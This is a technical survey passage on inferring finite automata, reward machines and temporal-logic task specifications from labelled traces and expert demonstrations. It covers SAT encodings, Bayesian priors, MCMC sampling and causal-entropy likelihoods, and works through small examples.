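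The saving depends on how regular the traces are. On length-ten traces over five letters, taken from the study of parity games (two-player games on graphs), the three-valued DFA had 747 states and the tree had 3,369,694. On random traces, the tree was only about three times larger than the three-valued DFA. Even this smaller saving helped. On problems with fourteen states, DFAMiner solved 69 to 76 percent within 20 minutes, while two tools that used the full tree solved 19 and 23 percent.

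Leaving out most of the traces at first also shrinks the formula. Zakirzyanov (2020) builds an automaton from some of the traces, checks it against all of them, and uses the ones it gets wrong to correct the next attempt. If no DFA with n states fits the smaller set, none fits the full set either.

### Decompositions and their Pareto fronts

Some tasks are easier to describe as several small automata that must all accept. For example, an agent may have to see a red tile before a blue one and, independently, a green tile before a yellow one. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (Lauffer, Yalcinkaya et al., 2022) learns one DFA for each ordering in a task of this form, whereas a single DFA for the same language has nine states. Each DFA gets its own copy of the variables. Every DFA must accept every success, and at least one must reject each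 failure.

When a solution consists of several DFAs, there may be no single smallest one. Two DFAs with three states each, for example, are neither smaller nor larger than a pair with two and four states. Lauffer and colleagues therefore look for the Pareto front, which contains every workable combination of sizes in which no DFA can shrink without another growing. The search starts with one state for each DFA and adds one state at a time. A branch ends when the solver finds a decomposition or when an earlier solution is at least as small in every DFA. With ten traces and a limit of ten minutes, the search handled up to eleven DFAs for orderings of two symbols and up to eight for orderings of four.

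A Pareto front contains only one decomposition for each combination of sizes, even if many others have the same sizes, so it is not a version space. In the two-letter example with two DFAs, the sizes (1, 1) fail and (1, 2) work. The one-state DFA has to accept everything, so the other can be any of the eight candidates, but the front includes only one of them. To find the rest, the learner would have to add blocking clauses at each point of the front.

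In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) apply three-valued DFAs to this problem. They can't use the smallest one because different DFAs in a decomposition may reject different failed traces, so each failed trace needs its own node. On the parity-game traces above, this raises the size from 747 to 443,763 states, still far fewer than the tree has. With six DFAs and orderings of four symbols, their method solved 1,089 of 1,090 problems, while the tree-based method solved 72 and usually ran out of memory.

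In the compact encoding, two traces that share a node can reach different states of the target, so Meng and colleagues allow such a node to map to several states at once. As a result, two solutions can describe the same DFAs and differ only in the x variables. A blocking clause containing only the transition and accepting-state variables rules out both solutions.

Meng and colleagues also define a different optimum, which minimises the total number of states over any number of DFAs and breaks ties by preferring a larger number of similarly sized DFAs. Ten states can be divided in twelve ways if each DFA has at least two. Their algorithm tries these divisions in order of preference and returns the first decomposition that works, so it produces one answer instead of the set that the Pareto front provides.

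### A unique minimum is not a unique answer

All the lists so far stop at the smallest n that works. Larger automata fit too, and the two-letter example is small enough that we can count the ones with three states. With breadth-first numbering, a leads from state 1 to state 2. If b leads from state 1 to state 3, the other four transitions are unrestricted, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possibilities. If b leads from state 1 to state 1 or 2, then state 2 must have at least one transition to state 3, which gives 2 × 5 × 9 = 90. State 3 can be accepting or rejecting in each of these 171 cases, so there are 342 solutions.

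In 90 of the 342 solutions, two of the states behave identically and the DFA accepts one of the eight two-state languages. The other 252 solutions accept 252 different languages, each of which needs exactly three states. Breadth-first numbering removes renamed copies but not redundant states. At the minimum size, no solution has a redundant state, because minimising it would give a smaller consistent DFA. Above the minimum size, the learner has to minimise each DFA the solver returns and discard the repeats.

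Now suppose the learner sees b fail and aa and ab succeed. Of the eight two-state candidates, only candidate 1 remains, which accepts every trace with at least one a. These traces use every transition of the two-state DFA, leaving none free, so the solver correctly reports a unique minimum. But 22 of the three-state languages also fit. One accepts the traces that start with a. In the robot version, this means the robot must visit the charger first, whereas candidate 1 lets it go there at any time. Another accepts the traces in which the number of a's is not a multiple of three.

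The trace ba separates candidate 1 from the language of traces that start with a. Of the 23 languages with up to three states, 17 accept ba and 6 reject it. A learner that stopped at two states would report no disagreement. Similarly, larger DFAs may also fit the strings in the random twelve-state problems that have a single solution.

The five traces do not support candidate 1 over the 22 alternatives, so only a prior that favours small automata can justify preferring it.

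### When the list is too long

The simplest way to handle a long list of solutions is to stop after the first k. The Python library *dfa-identify* has one function that lists all the minimum-size DFAs and another that returns only the first one it finds, which is arbitrary. DISS, a method for inferring tasks from an expert's demonstrations, uses the first 20 DFAs.

The first k solutions are not a fair sample. Their order depends on which variables the solver sets first and which values it tries, and consecutive solutions are often similar. If a solver starts by making b loop on the start state, its first four solutions in the two-letter example are candidates 1 to 4. All four reject the trace b, although half of the full list accepts it. The library can also list DFAs with more self-loops first, which makes the order predictable but favours tasks in which most events change nothing.

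Hashing gives a fairer sample. The learner picks a random subset of the variables, chooses even or odd at random, and adds a constraint that the number of true variables in the subset must have that parity. Each constraint keeps half of the solutions on average, so about 1 in 2^m remain after m constraints. The learner adds constraints until few enough solutions are left to list in full, then draws one of them at random. Repeating this with new constraints gives a nearly uniform sample. Multiplying the number of remaining solutions by 2^m also gives an estimate of the total number of solutions.

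In the two-letter example, one possible constraint requires b to lead to the accepting state from both states or from neither. Candidates 2, 4, 5 and 7 satisfy it. Two of them accept b and two reject it, and the estimated total is 2 × 4 = 8, which is correct. A constraint that involves only the transition on a from the start state works badly, because the data determine that transition and so the constraint keeps either all eight candidates or none. UniGen, a sampling tool, and ApproxMC, a counting tool, use enough random constraints and repetitions to give proven bounds on the error.

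The DFA learners described here return one automaton or a list in the solver's order, so it is uncertain how well hashing would work on their formulas. Long parity constraints are hard for ordinary SAT solvers, and even a twelve-state DFA over two letters has 288 transition variables. The parity constraints should cover only the transitions and accepting states. Otherwise, if the encoding allows several x values for the same DFA, some DFAs would be more likely than others.

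A learner can test a single trace without listing or sampling automata. It runs the solver twice, once with the trace added to the data as a success and once with it added as a failure. If both formulas have solutions, the trace is undecided for that number of states. With the five traces above, the solver would find no two-state DFA that rejects ba, but it would find a three-state DFA that does.

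Even with a uniform sampler, the probability of drawing a candidate depends on whether the sampler draws from solutions or languages. After those five traces, the three-state formula has 36 solutions with breadth-first numbering, and 14 of them encode candidate 1 with a redundant state. A uniform draw returns candidate 1 with probability 14/36 (about 39 percent) if it is from the solutions, but 1/23 (about 4 percent) if it is from the 23 languages.

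## Weighing the candidates and sampling them by Markov chain Monte Carlo

To get a posterior, a learner has to choose a prior and a likelihood. The choice of prior alone determines whether candidate 1 has a probability of 39 or 4 percent after the same five traces. The learner can calculate the posterior exactly for a short list of candidates. If the list would be too long, it can use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each automaton in proportion to its posterior probability.

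### What the prior counts

The five traces are two failures, b and the empty trace, and three successes, a, aa and ab. The languages that still fit them are candidate 1, which requires at least one a, and 22 languages that need three states.

The simplest prior gives every language the same probability, which leaves candidate 1 with 1/23. Another gives the same probability to every transition table, which lists the target of every transition and the verdict of every state. With three states and a fixed start, there are 3⁶ × 2³ = 5,832 tables. Of these, 108 fit the five traces, and 64 of the 108 describe candidate 1, so its probability is 64/108, or 0.59. Candidate 1 has so many tables because it needs only two of the three states. The third can duplicate one of the others, or it can be unreachable and have any transitions. An even prior over tables therefore favours simple languages without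 an explicit penalty for complexity.

A third kind of prior charges for size directly. Writing down an n-state DFA over two letters takes 2n log₂ n + n bits, since each of the 2n transitions picks one of n states and each state needs one bit for its verdict. If every bit halves the prior, a two-state DFA has a weight of 1/64 and a three-state DFA has a weight of 1/5,832. The posterior probability of candidate 1 is then

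(1/64) / (1/64 + 22/5,832) ≈ 0.81.

This calculation counts each language once. But the two non-start states of a three-state DFA can swap numbers, so each of the 22 rivals has two tables. Counting both doubles the rivals' weight and lowers candidate 1's probability to 0.67. A random walk over all two-state and three-state tables would also visit the 64 three-state tables that describe candidate 1, and including these raises its probability to 0.78.

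| Prior | Probability of candidate 1 | Probability that ba fails |
|---|---|---|
| even over languages | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| even over three-state tables | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| size penalty, each language once | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| size penalty, each renaming separately | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| size penalty, every table separately | 0.78 | 0.06 |

There is little reason to count copies of an automaton separately when they differ only in how their states are numbered. A sampler that works with tables can correct for these copies by dividing each table's weight by the number of ways to renumber its states. The correction is small here but grows quickly with the number of states.

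All five rows leave out automata with four or more states. There are 21,504 four-state tables that fit the traces, and each language that needs all four states is represented by six of them, so there are at most 3,584 such languages. Including them could lower the 0.81 to 0.68 at worst. Larger automata would lower it further, though by less and less, as long as each language counts once. If every table counts separately, the penalty exactly cancels the growth in the number of tables, so every size gets the same total weight and the weights have no finite sum unless the learner caps the number of states.

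A weaker penalty can leave most of the prior probability on large automata, because there are so many of them. In *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013) infer machines that generate binary sequences, using a prior proportional to e^(−βn) for a machine with n states. Their library contains 1, 7, 78, 1,388 and 35,186 machines with one, two, three, four and five states respectively. Without a penalty (β = 0), the five-state machines hold 96 percent of the prior. With β = 2 they still hold 63 percent, although each of them is far less probable than the one-state machine. With β = 4 the one-state machine holds 86 percent. Strelioff and Crutchfield use β = 4 and advise testing how much the result depends on this choice.

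### Wrong labels and noisy rewards

The calculations above use a hard likelihood, which is always 1 or 0. If labels can be wrong, a softer rule is more suitable. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. An automaton that disagrees with k of m labels then has the likelihood

P(D | h) = ε^k × (1 − ε)^(m − k).

Each disagreement multiplies the likelihood by ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 this factor is 1/9, a penalty of about 3.2 bits, while the penalty for a third state is 6.5 bits. In the exactly-once task, every two-state candidate wrongly accepts aaa. If aaa fails in one or two episodes, a two-state candidate is still more probable than the correct three-state automaton, since the failures may be labelling errors. After a third failure, the correct automaton becomes more probable. With ε = 0.01, a single failure is enough. A solver that tolerates up to K wrong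 labels is cruder, because it treats K errors the same as none and K + 1 errors as impossible.

The formula assumes errors are independent. If a broken sensor mislabels the same trace every time, repeated episodes only raise the posterior probability of the wrong automaton.

Noisy rewards cause more trouble for a hard likelihood, because almost every reward differs slightly from the last. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a mining task in which an agent must fetch equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market where prices fluctuate. An ordinary reward machine can fit such data only if no event sequence repeats with a different price, and even then it needs extra states to reproduce each random price.

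The paper's stochastic reward machines output a probability distribution at each transition instead of a number. A machine counts as consistent if every observed reward lies within a fixed distance of the mean it predicts. This rule is still all-or-nothing. It matches a likelihood with uniform noise of known width, so it doesn't rank consistent machines by how close their means are to the data. In the paper's example, one event gives rewards between 0 and 1 and another gives rewards between 10 and 100, which requires a tolerance of 45. The predicted mean for the first event can then be anything from −44 to 45, so the algorithm has to set it in a separate step, to the midpoint of the observed rewards. A likelihood with bell-shaped noise would give higher weight to means near the observed rewards without that step.

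This simple rule makes a large difference when rewards are noisy. In ten runs of the mining task, the new algorithm reached the best policy faster than a baseline that replayed each contradicting trace 20 times and averaged the rewards. A learner built for noise-free rewards ran out of time while inferring larger and larger machines. In a second task, growing and selling crops, the same sequence of steps rarely occurred twice, so the baseline got stuck trying to collect five samples of each sequence. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

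### When only successes are observed

A size penalty works badly if the learner never sees a failure. Bordais and Neider point out in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that the one-state DFA that accepts everything then always fits. It is also the smallest. Suppose a, ab and abb are the only data. The accept-everything DFA has a size penalty of one bit, so its weight is 1/2. The only two-state languages that fit are candidates 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a weight of 1/64 each. Among automata with up to two states, accepting everything therefore has a probability of 0.89, and further successes can't lower it because they can only rule out other candidates.

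Bordais and Neider look for the DFA with at most n states that accepts all the successes and as few other traces of up to 2n − 2 symbols as possible. They prove that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete. Their algorithm was slower than the best existing one, but a faster approximate version gave the existing algorithm a promising starting point.

The same idea works as a likelihood. If each success is a random draw from the traces that the task accepts, a more permissive automaton spreads its probability over more traces, so each observed trace is less likely under it. There are 15 traces of up to three symbols over two letters. The automaton for "a, then any number of b's" accepts three of them, so each success is five times as probable under it as under the DFA that accepts everything. Its prior weight is 2,916 times smaller, because as a complete DFA it needs three states.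 It therefore has the higher posterior weight only from the fifth success, when the likelihood ratio reaches 5⁵ = 3,125. This reasoning assumes random draws, and an agent that repeats a familiar route provides many successes that are not.

Some data can't change the odds between two candidates under any likelihood. Candidate 1 and "starts with a" give different verdicts only on traces that start with b and contain an a. If the robot always visits the charger first, the odds between them stay at 91 to 1 under the size penalty, however many episodes it completes. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this for environments that depend on history through a finite automaton. Even visiting every state of the automaton is not enough to tell two candidates apart. In their example, an agent in a maze can wait or run, and only running reveals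 whether the maze depends on an earlier cue. An agent that always waits reaches both states that store the cue but never learns whether this dependence exists.

### A random walk over transition tables

With a prior and a likelihood, the learner can compute the weight P(D | h) × P(h) of any single automaton h. Converting these weights into probabilities requires dividing by P(D), their sum over all automata, which is hard to compute. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm avoids this sum. For DFAs of a fixed size, it works as follows.

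1. Start from a DFA with a positive weight, such as one that a solver returns.
2. Pick one entry of its table at random, either a transition or a state's verdict, and propose a different value at random.
3. Run the traces through the changed DFA and divide its weight by the weight of the current one. Call the ratio r.
4. If r is at least 1, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with probability r. After a rejection, count the current DFA once more.
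5. Return to step 2. Discard the early part of the walk, called the burn-in, and use the rest as the sample.

P(D) cancels in the ratio, so the learner never needs to compute it. Suppose one DFA is nine times as probable as its neighbour. The walk always accepts a move to the more probable DFA but accepts only one in nine proposals to go back, so in the long run it spends nine times as long at the more probable one. This relies on the two moves being equally likely to be proposed. If they aren't, r must be multiplied by the chance of proposing the reverse move divided by the chance of proposing the move itself.

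A two-state table has six entries, and the original two traces leave three transitions undecided. The walk accepts every proposal to change one of these transitions. It rejects every change to the other three entries, because each would contradict a label. The walk therefore accepts half of all proposals and visits each of the eight candidates one eighth of the time. The learner estimates the probability that ab succeeds as the share of sampled DFAs that accept it, which approaches 1/2.

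### Islands of consistent automata

A hard likelihood can leave parts of the space unreachable from one another. Suppose that after the original two traces, bb fails and abb succeeds, leaving candidates 1, 3, 6 and 8. The letter b loops on both states in candidates 1 and 3 but switches between the states in candidates 6 and 8, so moving from the first pair to the second means changing both b transitions. Changing only one of them turns candidate 1 into candidate 5, which accepts bb, or candidate 2, which rejects abb. The hard likelihood gives both probability zero, so a walk that changes one transition at a time can't pass through them.

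A walk that starts at candidate 1 therefore visits only candidates 1 and 3, however long it runs. Both reject the trace b, so the learner estimates b's probability of success as 0, although the true posterior probability is 1/2.

A soft likelihood lets the walk move between the islands by passing through automata that get some labels wrong. Candidates 2 and 5 each get one label wrong, so with ε = 0.1 the walk accepts a proposal to enter either one with probability 1/9, and from there it can move to another island. If the labels are reliable, the learner can discard every sampled automaton that gets a label wrong, and the remaining samples follow the hard posterior. With many traces, however, few samples may be free of errors.

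Parallel tempering handles this by running several walks at once. A walk with penalty c gives a table with k wrong labels the weight e^(−ck) times its prior. Walks with small penalties roam widely, while walks with large ones stay close to the data. Every so often, two walks i and j propose to swap tables and accept with probability

min(1, exp((c_i − c_j) × (k_i − k_j))).

A strict walk always takes a loose walk's table if that table has no more errors than its own. The strict walk can thereby reach another island without crossing the gap itself. The learner keeps only the strictest walk's samples.

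Another remedy is to let the walk change two transitions at a time. It can then cross the gap in one step by changing both b transitions, which are one of the six possible pairs in a two-state table. In larger automata, a randomly chosen pair of changes is rarely the right one. A twelve-state DFA over two letters, for example, has 264 possible changes to a single transition and 33,396 possible changes to a pair.

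Merge and split moves use the structure of the automaton to make better proposals. A split replaces one state with two copies and divides the incoming transitions between them, and a merge reverses this. With candidate 1 and the five traces from the start of this section, for example, the walk can split the accepting state so that `a` leads from the first copy to the second and then loops there. The language stays the same, so the likelihood does too. Then sending `a` from the second copy back to the start yields the automaton that accepts a trace if the number of `a`'s is not a multiple of three. These moves also change the number of states, so we can compare automata of different sizes in a single walk. Because a state can usually split in several ways and only one merge undoes each split, the acceptance ratio needs the extra factor for unequal proposals.

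Adding a spare state is sometimes enough by itself to connect the islands. If candidate 1 has a spare, unreachable rejecting state whose transitions both lead to the accepting state, the walk can first redirect the accepting state's b transition to the spare state, and then redirect the start state's b transition to the accepting state. Every automaton along the way fits all four traces, and the last one accepts the same language as candidate 6. A learner may therefore do better to sample tables with more states than seem necessary, provided it accounts for the effect on the prior.

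### Checking that the walk has converged

Statistics that depend on state numbers are a poor guide to convergence. State 3 in one walk may play the role of state 5 in another, and the numbering can change during a single walk. Two walks that have sampled the same languages equally well may therefore differ in their averages over entries of the transition table, such as how often the symbol *a* leads from state 3 to state 1.

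Predictions do not depend on the numbering, so the learner can use them to test whether walks have converged. It starts several walks from very different automata, chooses traces that none of them used as data, and computes the share of each walk's samples that accept each trace. If the shares vary more between walks than chance would explain, the walks have not converged. In the island example, a walk from candidate 1 gives b a success probability of 0 and a walk from candidate 8 gives it 1, even though each walk looks stable by itself.

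The choice of traces used to compare the walks matters, since all the walks will agree on traces close to the data. Bordais and Neider recall that if two DFAs with at most n states have different languages, they disagree on some trace of at most 2n − 2 symbols. With a two-symbol alphabet, this means checking seven traces for two states but 524,287 for ten, so in the larger case the learner has to test a random selection. Agreement still doesn't guarantee that the walks have converged, because they may all have started in the same isolated group of automata.

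If the held-out traces have labels, the learner can also check whether traces with a predicted probability of 0.8 succeed about 80 percent of the time. This tests the prior and likelihood as well as the walk. Walks that agree can still be wrong if the true automaton has more states than the tables allow.

### Samplers for probabilistic automata

The best-developed samplers infer probabilistic automata, which generate sequences instead of accepting or rejecting them. In each state, the automaton emits the next symbol at random, with probabilities specific to that state. The data are sequences without success labels, and the likelihood measures how well the automaton predicts each next symbol.

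The symbol probabilities are unknown too, but the learner can average over them exactly. With two symbols and a flat prior, which Strelioff and Crutchfield use, a state that emitted one symbol x times and the other y times contributes a factor of x! y! / (x + y + 1)! to the likelihood. Five identical symbols give 1/6, while a particular sequence of three and two gives 1/60. An automaton therefore gets a higher likelihood if its states separate situations in which different symbols follow, which can justify extra states.

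*Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata* (Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, 2010) uses this kind of likelihood in a Metropolis-Hastings sampler. The number of states has no upper limit, but the prior favours transitions to states already in use, especially states that the same symbol has led to before. Each step proposes a new target for one transition, drawn from the prior, so the prior cancels and the acceptance ratio is the ratio of the likelihoods. Transitions that the data never use don't affect the likelihood, so the sampler leaves them out and draws a target for one only when a change makes the data reach it.

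Pfau and colleagues trained the sampler on 100 sentences from *Alice in Wonderland*, discarded 15,000 samples as burn-in and used 3,500 for prediction. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next character. Averaging over the sampled automata gave a perplexity of 5.13, compared with 5.46 for the single most probable one. A standard model that predicts each character from the three before it also reached 5.13, but it needed 2,023 states, while the sampled automata had 366 on average. Models with longer contexts did better, reaching 4.69 with 10,838 states. On mouse DNA, the average and the single most probable automaton both scored 3.72. To monitor convergence, Pfau and colleagues plotted the log likelihood and the number of states. These measures don't depend on state names, but they would not have revealed the islands above, since candidates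 1 and 6 both have two states and fit the data perfectly.

Chihiro Shibata and Ryo Yoshinaka used a different sampler to win PAutomaC, a 2012 competition in learning probabilistic automata. The competition had 48 artificial problems, with automata of 5 to 75 states and 20,000 or 100,000 training strings each (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013, *PAUTOMAC*). Shibata and Yoshinaka allowed several transitions for the same state and symbol, so the data no longer determine which states the automaton passed through. Their collapsed Gibbs sampler redraws the state at one position in a string at a time, given the states at all other positions. "Collapsed" means the transition probabilities are averaged out in advance.

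The sampler's perplexity was within 0.1 of the true automaton's on every problem. Verwer and colleagues note that a state-merging method beat it on problems with a deterministic target. But in their score table, state merging led on only nine of the 16 deterministic problems, never by more than 0.008, and trailed by 0.15 to 0.69 on three of the other seven. The sampler's main drawback was the computation it required. Shibata and Yoshinaka had to find the number of states and a smoothing setting by cross-validation, and in *Marginalizing Out Transition Probabilities for Several Subclasses of PFAs* (2012) they describe the method as consuming "large computation resources".

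Strelioff and Crutchfield compute the posterior probability of all 36,660 machines in their library instead of using a random walk, so islands and burn-in are not a problem. One test source never produced two 0s in a row. The correct machine had a probability of 78.7 percent after 64 symbols and 99.998 percent after 16,384. With short sequences, using only the most probable machine often made the results look more certain than they were.

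In the hardest test, the source needed infinitely many states, so no machine in the library was correct. After 16,384 symbols, the most probable machine had a posterior probability of only 8.63 percent, and four others were almost as probable. The posterior still gave an accurate estimate of how random the source was, so a learner can predict some things well without settling on one automaton.

### Samplers for labelled traces

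Papers that use MCMC to sample plain DFAs or reward machines with observed labels or rewards are much harder to find. Murjani and Patel review Bayesian work on automata and history-dependent rewards but cite no such sampler. The closest papers address different problems. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers reward machines from an expert's behaviour by simulated annealing, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over a machine's current state.

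The method carries over easily because checking a label only requires running the trace through the DFA. But labels can make the space harder to explore than symbol counts do. In a probabilistic automaton, a poor transition usually just lowers the likelihood, but under a hard likelihood a single wrong label rules out a DFA. After the five traces, for example, every change to candidate 1's two-state table contradicts a label, so a walk limited to two-state DFAs never leaves candidate 1.

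When few automata fit the traces, a solver can list them up to a chosen size, and the learner can weight each one by its prior, as in the calculation that gave 0.81. This gives the exact posterior for that range of sizes. MCMC becomes worthwhile when the list is too long, and the solver can still supply different starting points for the walks.

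## Inferring the task automaton from expert demonstrations

Sometimes the traces are unlabelled, and the learner's only evidence is recordings of an expert who knows the task. If a robot's operator drives past the charger and on to the loading bay, a task that ends at the charger becomes less probable. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, offers several ways to measure the decrease. The priors over automata can stay the same, but the likelihood must now give the probability of the expert's actions under each candidate.

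### From action values to a likelihood

Topper, Velasquez and Atia give a direct version for reward machines in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*. The learner does the following for each candidate machine.

1. It combines the machine with the environment. A combined state is a pair, made up of the robot's position and the state that the machine has reached after the events so far. A grid of 16 cells and a four-state machine give 64 pairs.
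2. It computes the value Q of every action in every pair, which is the total reward the expert can expect by taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Rewards depend only on the current pair, so standard planning methods work.
3. It runs the recorded events through the machine to find out which pair the expert was in at each step.
4. It assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely.

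Write x for the position, w for the events so far and c for the chosen action. The last assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is then

P(c | x, w) = exp(α Q(x, w, c)) / Σ exp(α Q(x, w, c′)),

where the sum runs over all actions c′ available at x. The number α measures how rational the expert is. At α = 0 the expert acts at random, and as α grows the expert comes closer to always choosing the best action. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over all its steps. The environment's random outcomes also have probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate, so they cancel.

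When learning from expert demonstrations, the learner has to solve a planning problem for every candidate automaton it considers, whereas checking a label only requires running a trace through a DFA. This limits how many candidates it can try.

### Tasks that either pass or fail

The value Q in this formula assumes that the expert acts perfectly after the current step, although the formula itself says that the expert sometimes errs. The principle of maximum causal entropy removes this mismatch. Among all the policies that complete the task with a given probability, it selects the one whose actions are as random as possible given what the expert has seen so far. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, apply it to tasks that an episode either passes or fails. The learner works backwards from the end of the episode:

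- at the end, V = λ if the episode passed and V = 0 if it failed;
- the value Q of an action is the average of V over the action's possible outcomes;
- before the end, V = ln Σ exp(Q), summed over the available actions;
- the expert takes an action with probability exp(Q − V).

The number λ plays the role of α. The learner can adjust λ until the predicted success rate matches a chosen value, such as the share of demonstrations that pass.

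The two-letter example shows how the two likelihoods differ. Suppose the eight candidates remain after the two labelled traces, and an expert now makes exactly two visits per episode, each to the charger (a) or the loading bay (b). The expert visits the loading bay and then the charger, and nobody records whether this trace passed. Passing earns a reward of 1, and α = λ = 3.

| Candidate | Two-symbol traces that pass | Likelihood of ba, Boltzmann | Likelihood of ba, causal entropy | Posterior, causal entropy |
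|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aa, ab, ba | 0.48 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 2 | aa, ba | 0.48 | 0.48 | 15% |
| 3 | ab, ba | 0.48 | 0.48 | 15% |
| 4 | ba | 0.91 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 5 | all four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 6 | aa, ba | 0.48 | 0.48 | 15% |
| 7 | ab, bb | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 8 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8% |

Candidate 4 gains the most because `ba` is its only way to pass. Under candidate 1, an expert who starts with `a` passes whatever comes next, while one who starts with `b` can still fail. The causal entropy model accounts for this risk and predicts that the expert will usually start with `a`, whereas the Boltzmann model leaves it out and treats both first moves as equally good.

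In this example the expert's moves always work, so the causal entropy model makes all passing traces equally likely. As λ grows, the model approaches the previous section's assumption that each success is a random draw from the traces the task accepts.

Candidate 5 accepts every two-symbol trace and candidate 8 accepts none, so under either one the expert has no reason to prefer one action to another. Both candidates therefore get the same probability, and no number of two-visit demonstrations can distinguish them.

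### Searching 930 specifications

An older likelihood avoids planning. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use maximum entropy without the causal condition. Let p be the rate at which the demonstrator passes a task and r the rate at which random actions pass it. The probability of a demonstration is then its probability under random actions, multiplied by

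- p / r if the demonstration passes,
- (1 − p) / (1 − r) if it fails.

The learner can estimate p from the demonstrations, so it only has to compute r for each candidate. If all five demonstrations pass both of two candidate tasks, and random actions pass the first 10% of the time and the second 50% of the time, the first task is 5⁵ = 3,125 times as likely as the second. The derivation also gives a task and its opposite about the same score, so the paper rules out any task that the demonstrator passes less often than random actions do.

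In the experiment, a robot on a grid already knew that it had to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to convey a missing rule, that after touching water the robot must visit a drying tile before it recharges. A small grammar generated 930 possible rules. The algorithm orders them by implication, because random actions satisfy a stricter rule at most as often as a looser rule that it implies. When the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule therefore scores at least as high, and the algorithm can skip the looser one. It computed r for only 172 of the 930 rules, at about 0.4 seconds each, and found the missing rule in about 95 seconds.

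The algorithm returns only this MAP estimate, although it has scores for many of the other specifications. The paper leaves averaging over all the specifications to future work. The choice of the 930 rules matters a great deal because the score favours the strictest rule that fits, and without a restricted class that would be a rule accepting only the demonstrations themselves.

Without the causal condition, the model makes errors when luck plays a part, because it treats lucky outcomes as if the expert could choose them. Suppose a shortcut works one time in ten and a safe road nine times in ten. With λ = 3, the model implies that the shortcut works 69 percent of the time when the expert takes it. An expert who avoids the shortcut then looks less sensible than they are.

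Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the causal version on a similar grid, where the robot slips to the left with probability 1/32. They used six unlabeled demonstrations, one of which failed because the robot kept slipping and could not dry off within the ten steps allowed. The table compares eight specifications by the natural logarithm of their likelihood, relative to an agent with no task.

| Specification | Relative log likelihood |
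|---|---|
| no requirement | 0 |
| avoid lava | −22 |
| recharge | 5 |
| do not recharge while wet | −10 |
| avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| avoid lava and do not recharge while wet | −2 |
| recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| all three rules | 27 |

The true task, with all three rules, has a log-likelihood 12 higher than that of the next best candidate, so under a uniform prior it is about 163,000 times as probable. This much certainty from six episodes depends on the model of the expert being right.

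A second test used a single demonstration that failed because of wind. The causal version still made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "recharge" or no requirement. The older version ranked the true task last of the four. It uses only whether the demonstration passed, and a failure counts most heavily against the task that random actions are least likely to pass, which here was the true one. The causal version also uses what the robot was trying to do when it slipped.

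This requires solving a planning problem for each specification. A naive method would build a tree of all possible actions and outcomes, which grows exponentially with episode length. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia instead use a binary decision diagram, which merges identical branches and skips choices that make no difference. Its size grows at most linearly with episode length. In the experiment, each diagram had fewer than 2,000 nodes and took at most two seconds to build.

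### Sampling temporal-logic formulas

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, keep a posterior over candidate formulas instead of choosing one. The formulas are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "b does not happen until a has happened". Each formula combines three kinds of clauses, which specify the conditions that must always hold, the subtasks the agent must complete, and the order in which it must complete them.

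The likelihood depends on the number of clauses in the formula. If each of N clauses were true or false at random, a trace would satisfy all of them with probability 1/2^N. A demonstration that satisfies them all therefore gets a weight of 2^N, so adding a clause that fits every demonstration doubles the formula's weight once per demonstration. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small positive weight, since demonstrators make mistakes.

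This calculation uses neither the expert's actions nor the layout of the environment, which makes it fast but sometimes misleading. Suppose the only road to the loading bay goes past the charger. Every trip then doubles the odds of the rule "charger before loading bay", even though the expert had no other route. With the Boltzmann likelihood, the odds would not change, because the rule does not change the value of any action.

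Shah and colleagues tried three priors over orderings. One puts all the subtasks in a single chain, another allows several independent chains, and the last allows branching trees. They draw 10,000 formulas with MCMC, discard the first 100, and compute a probability for each distinct formula in the sample.

In one simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding five threats. With enough demonstrations, inference found the exact specification using the prior with several chains, but it had still not found it after 30 demonstrations using the prior with trees. A simpler likelihood that ignored the number of clauses left too much probability on vague formulas that every demonstration satisfied. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

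Six people also laid a dinner table a total of 71 times. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, put out the right pieces for the meal, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior over several chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the prior over trees and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. People had placed them in that order in all but four demonstrations, so the method inferred a rule from a habit. Someone who sees only the top formula has no warning of this error, but a posterior can at least show how much probability remains on formulas without the extra rule.

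### Guessing labels for paths the expert did not take

A template of clauses keeps the search manageable but limits which tasks the learner can find. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), allow any DFA over the alphabet. They give each DFA an energy,

energy = size + surprise,

where size is the length of the DFA's description and surprise is −ln of the demonstrations' probability under the causal entropy model. The posterior probability is proportional to e^(−energy). One more unit of size divides it by about 2.7, a steeper penalty than the halving per bit in the previous section.

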